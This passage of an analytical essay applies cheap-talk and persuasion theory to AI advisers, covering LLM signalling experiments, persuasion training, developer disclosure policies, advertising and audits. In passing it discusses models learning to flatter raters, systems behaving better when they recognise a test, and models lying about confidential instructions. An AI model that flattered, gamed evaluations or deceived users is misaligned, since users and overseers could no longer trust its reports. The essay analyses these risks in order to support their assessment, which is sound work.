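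Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out a different limit of their experiment, that being vague would not have helped the models. The receiver adjusts to whatever rule a model follows, so full disclosure is the model's best rule, as it is for a committed sender. At b = 0.12, switching to the equilibrium intervals would more than triple the model's loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the same models would do with a payoff like the prosecutor's, which rewards hiding part of the truth. The researchers say they would test such a payoff next.

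### Intervals on request

A model might disclose everything because it can't work out the equilibrium. To test this, the researchers added a prompt telling the model that equilibrium messages divide the range into intervals. They gave it the correct number of intervals, but not where the cuts were. They then checked the text of each message for a correct equilibrium interval containing the state.

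Another prompt gave a number of intervals that was too high by two. No equilibrium has that many intervals at any of the biases tested. At b = 0.12, for example, if there were four intervals, each 4b longer than the one before, the first would need a negative length. A model that calculated the equilibrium could detect the error, while one that only complied would produce the requested number of intervals.

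| Model | Gave a correct equilibrium interval when the prompt had the right number | Gave one anyway when the number was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | at most 0.5% | 0% |

*The ranges cover the four positive biases.*

Only the reasoning models could state the intervals, and only with the hint. They did understand the game. When asked for the sender's and receiver's ideal actions in a given state, they got both right in 41 of 45 cases.

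Whether the models derived the intervals is less clear. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes overrode the wrong number and gave the true equilibrium, which suggests that it calculated the answer. GPT-5.5 usually used the wrong number, with labels such as "Interval 9", so when it did well with the right number, it could have been calculating or just using the number it was given. The formula for the cuts is also standard and has probably appeared in the models' training data.

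The hint raised the sending model's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, and made its messages less informative in 30. At b = 0.01, the four reasoning models' information scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. A company that describes optimal strategic behaviour in its adviser's prompt can therefore make the adviser less informative and less successful at its own goal.

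### How the first decoder misread the models

The first analysis of the interval prompt gave nearly the opposite result. The original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked when the messages were bare numbers. But with the hint, one model might write "Interval 7" in one message and give the interval's endpoints, 0.51 and 0.74, in another. The decoder treated the 7 and the 0.51 as values on the same scale.

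At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave an exact equilibrium interval in 80 percent of its messages, but the decoder classified it as a sender with only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. After the researchers treated numbers, intervals and labels separately, they estimated six intervals and a score of 0.54. They also had to fix the interval-counting method, which could never return more than two.

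An earlier alternative had also failed, because it represented each message by its general meaning, as text-comparison software does, and lost the value of the number the message contained. As a result, almost complete disclosure looked like babbling.

The original procedure gave no sign of an error. The researchers found it by reading the messages, and they recommend that any such benchmark include a measure with no fitted decoder. A human receiver faces the same risk, because an adviser who follows a fully informative rule can still be useless to someone who misunderstands its format.

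### Why cheap talk, and what changes when senders learn

Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk over Bayesian persuasion because a language model usually gives its advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. This is a reasonable description of the model itself, but it leaves open whether the developer can bind the model. Unlike a one-off listener, their receiver learns the sender's actual rule from a record of states and messages, though the sender is not bound to follow that rule.

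The eight models had not been trained in the game. An earlier study, *Cheap talking algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024), used reinforcement-learning senders, which learned by playing the game and adjusting their behaviour to get higher rewards. According to Hasani Balyani and colleagues, these senders tended to communicate less as the bias grew.

Training can push a sender towards either cheap talk or persuasion, depending on how the receiver reacts. Suppose a sender with a constant bias starts by reporting the exact state. If training rewards each message while the receiver's responses stay fixed, the sender gets a higher reward for exaggerating slightly, so it learns to exaggerate. The receiver later adjusts, and the messages can gradually become less informative. If training instead compares whole reporting rules, and lets the receiver adapt fully to each one before measuring the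 sender's reward, full disclosure gets the highest reward.

When several agents learn together over a long interaction, each comes to know the others' strategies. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that this resembles the commitment assumption. The resemblance holds only if the sender's training accounts for the receiver's later reaction.

### Searching for a reporting rule in words

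Li and colleagues use language models as both sender and receiver in stories about recommendation letters, court cases and law enforcement. In the recommendation story, a professor has a written description of a student's background and writes a letter to an employer. The usual version of this problem reduces the student to "strong" or "weak" and the letter to "recommend" or "don't recommend".

Their method searches over prompts instead of retraining the models:

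1. Start with a few prompts for the sender and a few for the receiver.
2. Play every pair against each other and record the payoffs.
3. Find the equilibrium of the resulting table, in which each side may mix between its prompts.
4. Look for a new prompt that does better against the other side's mixture, and add it to the table.
5. Repeat until neither side can find an improvement.

For example, a sender's prompt might control how much detail about the student goes into the letter. Li and colleagues report that the method reproduces known results in the standard problems and finds effective strategies when the messages are free text or the game has several stages.

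A prompt chosen before the student's file arrives and used for every student is a reporting rule in the persuasion model. It binds the sender only if the model follows it and nobody can change it after the file arrives. Li and colleagues list "verbalized commitment assumptions" as a component of their method. The name suggests that the commitment is described to the models in words, which is weaker than having separate software draw the message from the announced rule.

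### Bargaining over the rule

A receiver who expects to meet the sender again may refuse to listen until the sender offers a better reporting rule. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of rule as a negotiation and use language models to predict its outcome.

Their payoffs fit a simple version of the recommendation problem. One third of students are strong. The professor gets 1 for every student hired, and the employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. If the professor recommends all the strong students and a share x of the weak ones, with x at most 1/2, his average payoff is (1 + 2x)/3 and the employer's is (1 − 2x)/3. The professor's best committed rule has x = 1/2, which gives him 2/3 and the employer 0. Honest letters give each of them 1/3.

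Lin and colleagues first tested five models on 62 settings with known solutions, running each setting 12 times. The answers of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the theory at 0.89 and 0.85. The three ordinary chat models had correlations between 0.28 and 0.49 and did not qualify for the main test.

In that test, the qualifying models played long-term persuasion games. When o3 played and the same side always proposed the rule, that side's average payoff was 0.66, almost the maximum. When the two sides took turns proposing, the side that made the final proposal averaged 0.49. In ordinary bargaining games with the same payoffs, the corresponding averages were 0.67 and 0.40. Lin and colleagues conclude that much of the sender's advantage in Bayesian persuasion comes from proposing first, in addition to what it gains from knowing the state.

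The game guarantees commitment, because the signal always follows the rule the sender announces. Once the two sides have agreed on a rule and a response, they can calculate their expected payoffs without drawing a state or sending a signal. The results therefore show how models negotiate over rules, but not whether a model that had agreed to write honest letters would still write an honest one for a weak student. The prompts also told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the experiment is better evidence of their ability to solve such games than of how they would behave as advisers.

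### Training models to persuade

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measures persuasion on 475 claims about controversial issues, drawn from four collections of debates and arguments. The sender argues for each claim, and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rates its own support for the claim from 1 to 7. The gain is the average rise in this rating after one or three rounds.

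| Sender | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The last row shows the small model after training on about 2,700 examples, with the rise in the receiver's support as the reward. Training nearly doubled its three-round gain, though the gain stayed far below the strongest model's. Some of the improvement carried over to receivers not used in training. With Mistral-7B, the three-round gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67.

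Cheng and You describe their framework as Bayesian persuasion, but the sender commits to a reporting policy only in their formal model. They tell the sender in the prompt that it knows the true state, or has informative signals about it, and may choose a signal and decide how to communicate it. The sender never announces a rule, and no software enforces one. In training, the sender receives the state before it writes, and the receiver's parameters stay fixed. Training therefore rewards whatever influences this particular receiver, so the procedure is much closer to cheap talk than to a committed policy.

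The gains are hard to reconcile with a Bayesian receiver, whose belief shouldn't rise on average when she knows that the sender will argue for every claim. Ratings need not move in proportion to beliefs, so they could rise somewhat even if the average belief didn't. But an average rise of 1.27 points over hundreds of claims more probably means that the receiver gave too little weight to the sender's motive. The gains also depend heavily on the receiver. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B's by 1.48.

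Cheng and You defend their receiver with a study in which 45 people reviewed transcripts of the three-round conversations. The reviewers judged the direction of the receiver's changes reasonable in 77 percent of cases after the first round and 85 percent after the third. Changing in a reasonable direction is a much weaker requirement than Bayesian updating, and meeting it doesn't show that the receiver discounts a one-sided source.

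A later study, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for doubt. It turned historical trials at London's Old Bailey into a game between a prosecution and a court. To test how models behave as the court, the researchers had a fixed script reveal the evidence in three equal portions. The models therefore had no control over the disclosure rule, though the script varied only the order of the evidence and eventually revealed all of it.

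The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation, while the smaller models' beliefs were further from it and more erratic. The smallest model tested was Llama-3.1-8B, the receiver in Cheng and You's main experiments.

Cheng and colleagues also trained small models to persuade several kinds of simulated decision-maker, including some that stuck to their prior beliefs or overreacted to evidence. These models changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against Bayesian decision-makers, and the advantage persisted when the decision-maker was GPT-5-mini.

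## Fixing an AI system's disclosure policy in advance

A language model's advice may be cheap talk, but its developer can decide in advance how the model will report, because it trains the model and writes its standing instructions before any user asks a question. An assessor can check whether this arrangement amounts to a committed reporting policy. Whether the policy helps the user also depends on what the developer gains from the user's decision.

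### Two conflicts of interest

Training can give an AI system aims that differ from the user's. For example, if training rewards answers that people rate highly, the system may learn to flatter them. A developer that gains nothing from the flattery has the same reason as the user to prevent it, and can train the system to report accurately and test whether it does. Committing the system to accurate reporting then solves the problem to the extent that the training works.

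A conflict between the developer's commercial interest and the user's is harder to remove, because the developer chooses the policy. Suppose 100 people on a free plan ask an assistant whether to upgrade. The paid plan would suit 30 of them, who would each gain 1 from it, and the other 70 would each lose 1. All 100 will follow a recommendation to upgrade if such recommendations are right at least half the time. A developer that earns the same from every upgrade is in the prosecutor's position. Its best policy is to recommend the paid plan to all 30 and to 30 of the others. Sixty people then upgrade, and their gains and losses cancel out. Under full disclosure, only the 30 who benefit would upgrade, for a total gain of 30.

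Users would gain nothing from the advice even if the developer published this policy and followed it perfectly, so binding the system more tightly to the policy would not help them.

Changing what the developer earns can make full disclosure its best policy. This happens if unsuited customers can cancel and each cancellation costs the developer more than the sale brought in. Some commercial interests also don't lead to pooling. A developer that wants every user to buy slightly more than they need, by the same amount in each case, has a constant bias and would choose full disclosure if losses are quadratic. An assessor should therefore ask how the developer's profit varies with the facts of the case, as well as whether the developer has an interest in the outcome.

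### What developers have promised

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The October 2025 version gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and no message in a conversation can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from companies that build apps on the models, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override.

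Three of the rules bear directly on disclosure:

- A root rule forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other providers of language models. In OpenAI's example, a user with little money asks about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough.
- The model may not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis.
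- The model should not lie, or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. This rule has only user-level authority, so an explicit instruction from OpenAI, an app maker or the user can override it.

The first rule covers OpenAI's commercial interest but not an app maker's. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop called Acme tells its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers back to Acme's products, and the assistant should comply. This policy pools states, because a customer hears about Acme's products whether or not a rival's would suit her better.

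An app maker can go further and have the model mislead users about itself. In one example, a company calls its assistant Fred and doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI considers it correct for Fred to reply that it isn't sure, but adds that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies, so the restriction applies to the company rather than the model.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in these products. OpenAI also says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

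Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a stricter default on honesty. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, including with white lies or misleading selections of true facts. An app maker may give Claude another name and have it decline to say which model it is. But Claude should not deny being Claude, so Fred's reply would be questionable at best.

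Advertising gives a developer a direct interest in what users buy. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans, and by August it had extended them to several other countries. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers. It labels the ads, separates them from the answer, and chooses them by matching advertisers to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertising.

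### Four questions for an assessor

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer fix the policy before seeing the case? | A log of which model, instructions and routing rules produced each answer | The model stays the same, but its instructions vary with the user or topic |
| Do users know the policy? | Every instruction that overrides a published default, and a test of what users infer from an answer | A public rule has a hidden exception |
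| Does the system follow it? | Unannounced tests that resemble ordinary use, with an outside grader | The system does well only on familiar test questions |
| Can the developer change it quietly? | A dated record of all changes, and repeated tests between announcements | The published text stays the same while behaviour changes |

### Did the developer fix the policy before seeing the case?

A model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The same input and settings should therefore give the same probabilities of each answer, which makes the model a fixed reporting rule, though possibly a randomized one.

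An assessor can study an AI system's disclosure rule far more closely than a human adviser's. She can put the same case to the model hundreds of times, or change one fact and leave the rest alone. An auditor of the prosecutor sees only one label for each defendant, but if she could query the prosecutor's rule 400 times about one innocent defendant, she could estimate how often it mislabels him to within about 5 percentage points.

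However, the weights are only part of the policy. The model's input also includes instructions that the user doesn't see, and perhaps information remembered from earlier conversations. OpenAI says it created the system level partly so that rules could vary by product and by user characteristics such as age. The policy also includes the software that decides which model answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT has used different models for sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, than for the rest.

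A developer can vary the instructions and the model without breaking the commitment if it also fixes the rules for varying them in advance. Protecting teenagers is a good reason for such a rule. But an assessor who tests the model without its instructions, or with only one set of them, has not tested the policy that users face. The ad system needs particular attention because it reacts to the conversation. If information about the chosen ads entered the model's input before it wrote its answer, the advice could vary with which advertisers were paying, even if the weights stayed fixed.

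### Do users know the policy?

Anyone can read the Model Spec, but few users will, and it would not tell them which defaults an app maker's instructions have overridden. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about these instructions. It encourages app makers to follow its transparency principles but does not require them to.

The cost of hidden instructions can fall on honest companies too. Suppose a shopper consults assistants run by many companies. A given product suits her with probability 0.3, and she buys if a recommendation makes that probability at least 0.5. Some assistants recommend the product only when it suits her. A share *h* of them have hidden instructions to recommend it always. If she can't tell the two groups apart, a recommended product suits her with probability

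0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*h*).

This falls below 0.5 once *h* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. She then ignores every assistant, including the honest ones. The arithmetic is the same as for the prosecutor, whose reports became worthless when credibility χ fell below 4/7. An honest company therefore gains from showing its instructions to users or to an auditor they trust, even if no law requires it.

Asking the system about its instructions is not a reliable check. Under the Model Spec, if OpenAI or an app maker has explicitly marked an instruction as confidential, the model should refuse to answer if it can, but lie rather than reveal the instruction. In OpenAI's example, the model eventually gives a false "no" because a refusal would have revealed the secret. OpenAI limits this exception to explicitly marked instructions and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use. An assessor would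 most want to see these instructions, so she has to get them from the company.

She should also check how users interpret the answers. In the laboratory experiments, many receivers who could see the sender's exact policy still applied it only roughly. A user who hears "this plan may suit you" needs some idea of how often the system would say that to someone the plan didn't suit. She can test this simply by showing people a sample of answers, asking how likely the recommendation is to be right, and comparing their estimates with the true rate.

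### Does the system follow it?

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and does not claim that they always follow it. It says the gap can arise because training lags behind a revision or accidentally teaches something that conflicts with the document. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere.

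The fullest public measurement of compliance is *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog. Guo and Wolfe tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. A response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

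| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is large, though Guo and Wolfe attribute some of it to changes in the Model Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. The difference between 89 and 87 percent is about one standard error if we treat the two results as independent, so it is weak evidence of a decline. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it graded its own responses as well as the other models'. The researchers checked the grading notes against human judgments of sample responses, which makes serious bias less likely, but an outside grader would be more convincing.

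A user can't tell from these scores how far to trust a particular piece of advice. Guo and Wolfe warn that they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such cases arise. A failure might be a clumsy answer or a harmful omission, so 87 percent is not an estimate of credibility χ. The test has only two or three prompts for each point, so it can also miss frequent failures. A model that broke one rule in 30 percent of cases would pass two prompts on that rule 49 percent of the time.

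The prompts were everyday requests, without attempts to trick the model. Assessment is harder if a system can recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI tells its models to act as if the side effects of their actions were real, even when they are probably in a test or simulation, so that measurements stay reliable. But a system that behaved better in tests would also appear to follow this instruction. It could pass any number of similar tests, so the assessor needs tests that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use, such as real conversations that users have agreed to share, with one relevant fact changed.

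The promise about advertising needs its own test. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its ads had not affected measures of consumer trust. That shows users had not lost confidence, but they might not have noticed a slight change in the answers.

OpenAI's product allows a better comparison, because users on the Free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. An assessor could open a set of Free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, ask the same questions in all of them and count how often the answers in each half favoured an advertiser. Comparing Free accounts with paid ones would be less reliable, because the plans don't always offer the same models.

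To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, such as a rise from 10 to 12 percent in how often answers mention an advertiser, the assessor would need about 3,800 answers from each group at the usual 5 percent significance level. She would then have tested only the effect of showing ads to that account. If OpenAI had trained the model to favour advertisers whether or not an account sees ads, the answers in both groups would be slanted in the same way. To rule that out, she would need to compare answers about companies before and after they became advertisers, or inspect how OpenAI trained the model.

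### Can the developer change it quietly?

OpenAI publishes dated summaries of its revisions to the Model Spec:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Root rules placed above OpenAI's own system messages; new rule against other objectives |
| October 27, 2025 | More guidance on mental health; new section on users' ties to other people |
| December 18, 2025 | New principles for users under 18 |
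| August 18, 2026 | Further guidance on teenagers and false premises; new section on being clear about capabilities and limits |

The September 2025 revision strengthened OpenAI's commitment. OpenAI's system messages used to have the same authority as the highest rules, but now they cannot override a root rule, including the rule against pursuing revenue. OpenAI can still rewrite the root rules, but only in the document, not in a message that users never see. The summaries of the three later revisions list no change to the honesty and revenue rules, though all three include unspecified minor edits.

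The published text and the model can change separately. OpenAI's models should follow the version of the Model Spec they were trained on and ignore later ones. Someone who reads the latest version may therefore be reading rules that the model they are using was never trained on.

Behaviour can also change without any revision to the rules. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings. It also shortened the time at the Extended setting, which users choose when they want more careful answers, and did not restore the earlier level until February 4. OpenAI disclosed this last reduction and described it as inadvertent. But a developer could also make such a change on purpose, and the Model Spec would look the same in either case.

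Outsiders can monitor developers' published documents for changes. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated versions of developers' pages with a *hash* of each, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. In August 2026 it recorded a change to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 that only replaced some links. A developer could also publish a hash of each version of the weights and hidden instructions it used, without revealing their contents. An auditor with access to them could later confirm that the model in use was the one she had tested, but not that it behaved well.

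A company can change the terms around a promise while keeping the promise itself. When ads began in February 2026, OpenAI said that they could not appear near sensitive topics such as health. By August, the company accepted some health and finance advertisers but still limited where their ads could appear (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). OpenAI continued to promise independent answers. But the value of influencing an answer depends on who is advertising, so each such change is a reason to repeat the test.

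A developer may also stop publishing. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* objects that releasing the full document means little unless OpenAI commits to keep releasing it, and asks what rules apply to models that the company uses only internally. I think the objection is right about commitment but too harsh about the document's value. Outsiders can test a developer's models against a public rule and would see if the developer withdrew it, although they can't learn from the rule what the developer will do next year.

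### What the law can enforce

General consumer law covers what a company tells its customers. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. If a company promised that ads didn't influence its AI system's answers and they did, the promise could be the basis for a case. But this law applies to what the system tells users only through a statement the company chose to make, and someone has to find evidence that the statement was false. It would be harder to bring a case against a company that promised nothing about its system's answers.

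Laws written for advanced AI require developers to publish information, but often on subjects other than the ordinary advice their systems give. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and forbids them to make materially false statements about following it. An assistant that nudged shoppers towards a sponsor would not violate such a plan. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. An auditor may confirm that a company follows its safety plan without examining any product recommendations, so an assessor should check whether the audit's scope includes ordinary advice before relying on the result.

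Even a law that made every developer publish a disclosure policy and follow it would leave the developer free to choose a coarse one.

### A firm that tells its workers less so that they report more

A firm may also withhold information to improve what its workers tell each other. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) studies a firm whose AI assistant passes information between two workers and shares the firm's objective. The firm fixes the assistant's disclosure policy in advance and everyone knows it, but the workers don't commit in advance to what they will disclose.

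The assistant knows the project's overall condition θ, for example the strength of demand. Each worker knows whether her local conditions call for an increase (X = 1) or a decrease (X = −1), and whether her own taste is for a strong response (T = 1) or a moderate one (T = −1). In a simplified version of the model, the firm wants her action to be θX, while she wants it to be (θ + βT)X, where β is the size of her bias. The game has four steps:

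1. The firm commits to a rule for disclosing θ.
2. The assistant observes θ and sends both workers the same message about it.
3. Each worker reports whatever she likes about her conditions and taste, and the assistant forwards both reports unchanged.
4. The workers choose their actions at the same time.

Each worker dislikes missing her own target and dislikes acting differently from her colleague. With a as her action, a′ as her colleague's and D as her target, her loss is

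(1 − γ)(a − D)² + γ(a − a′)²,

where γ is the weight on coordination. The firm has the same two concerns, but it measures each action against its own target.

When θ is above β, both tastes favor a change in the direction the firm wants, and the workers can report their local conditions honestly. Their tastes are harder to report honestly, because each worker wants her colleague's action to be close to her own target. The colleague adjusts only partly to what she reports, so she is tempted to overstate that target.

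If β = 1, γ = 0.2, and a worker with X = 1 has a moderate taste, her colleague's action moves, on average, by one sixth of the target she reports.

- If the workers expect θ to be 1.1, her target is 0.1. An honest report moves her colleague's average action to 0.02. Claiming a strong taste means reporting a target of 2.1, which moves it to 0.35 and overshoots. She prefers to be honest.
- If they expect θ to be 1.5, her target is 0.5. An honest report moves her colleague to 0.08, and the false one to 0.42, which is much closer to what she wants. She exaggerates.

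In general, reports about tastes are honest as long as the expected θ is at most β(1 + γ), which is 1.2 here. The firm can therefore keep reports honest in some states above 1.2 by sending the same message in those states as in some states below 1.2, so that the average θ across them is 1.2. It gives up some precision about the project in exchange for better coordination of the workers.

Suppose θ is uniform between 1 and 1.35 and the two tastes are equally likely. Applying the price-function method to this case gives the following results, with each loss measured against a policy of disclosing nothing:

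| What the assistant discloses about θ | Change in the firm's loss | Change in each worker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | −0.0006 | +0.0223 |
| Everything except where θ lies between 1.10 and 1.30 (best for the firm) | −0.0030 | +0.0040 |
| Everything except where θ lies between 1.07 and 1.33 | −0.0027 | 0 |

The policy that is best for the firm leaves both workers worse off than if the assistant had told them nothing about the project, even though its published rule could pass all four of the assessor's checks. Workers care more than the firm does about having their colleague adapt to their tastes, so losing honest reports about tastes in the highest states hurts them more.

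If the workers could refuse to use the assistant, the firm would have to widen the pool, as in the last row. This preserves honest reporting in more states and compensates the workers for what they lose, while the firm gives up only a tenth of its gain. Here the workers are better off with less disclosure, so a rule that simply required the firm to disclose more would hurt them.

These numbers come from a narrow range of project conditions, chosen to make the effect visible. If θ ranged from 1 to 2, full disclosure would give the firm about 98 percent of what it would get under the best policy. Sinchaisri and Wang's numerical comparisons also show that full disclosure captures most of the gain when workers agree with the firm on the direction of change.

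The firm's preference reverses when coordination matters more, with γ above √2 − 1 (about 0.41). It would then rather the workers not know each other's tastes, because they would accommodate those tastes too much. It discloses everything about the project and relies only on reports about local conditions, even in states where the workers would have reported their tastes honestly.

The timing of disclosure matters too. Sinchaisri and Wang show that releasing project information after workers have reported on local conditions can sustain honest reports in cases where releasing it first would have prevented them. Anyone assessing an AI system's disclosure policy should therefore check when the system discloses information as well as what it discloses.
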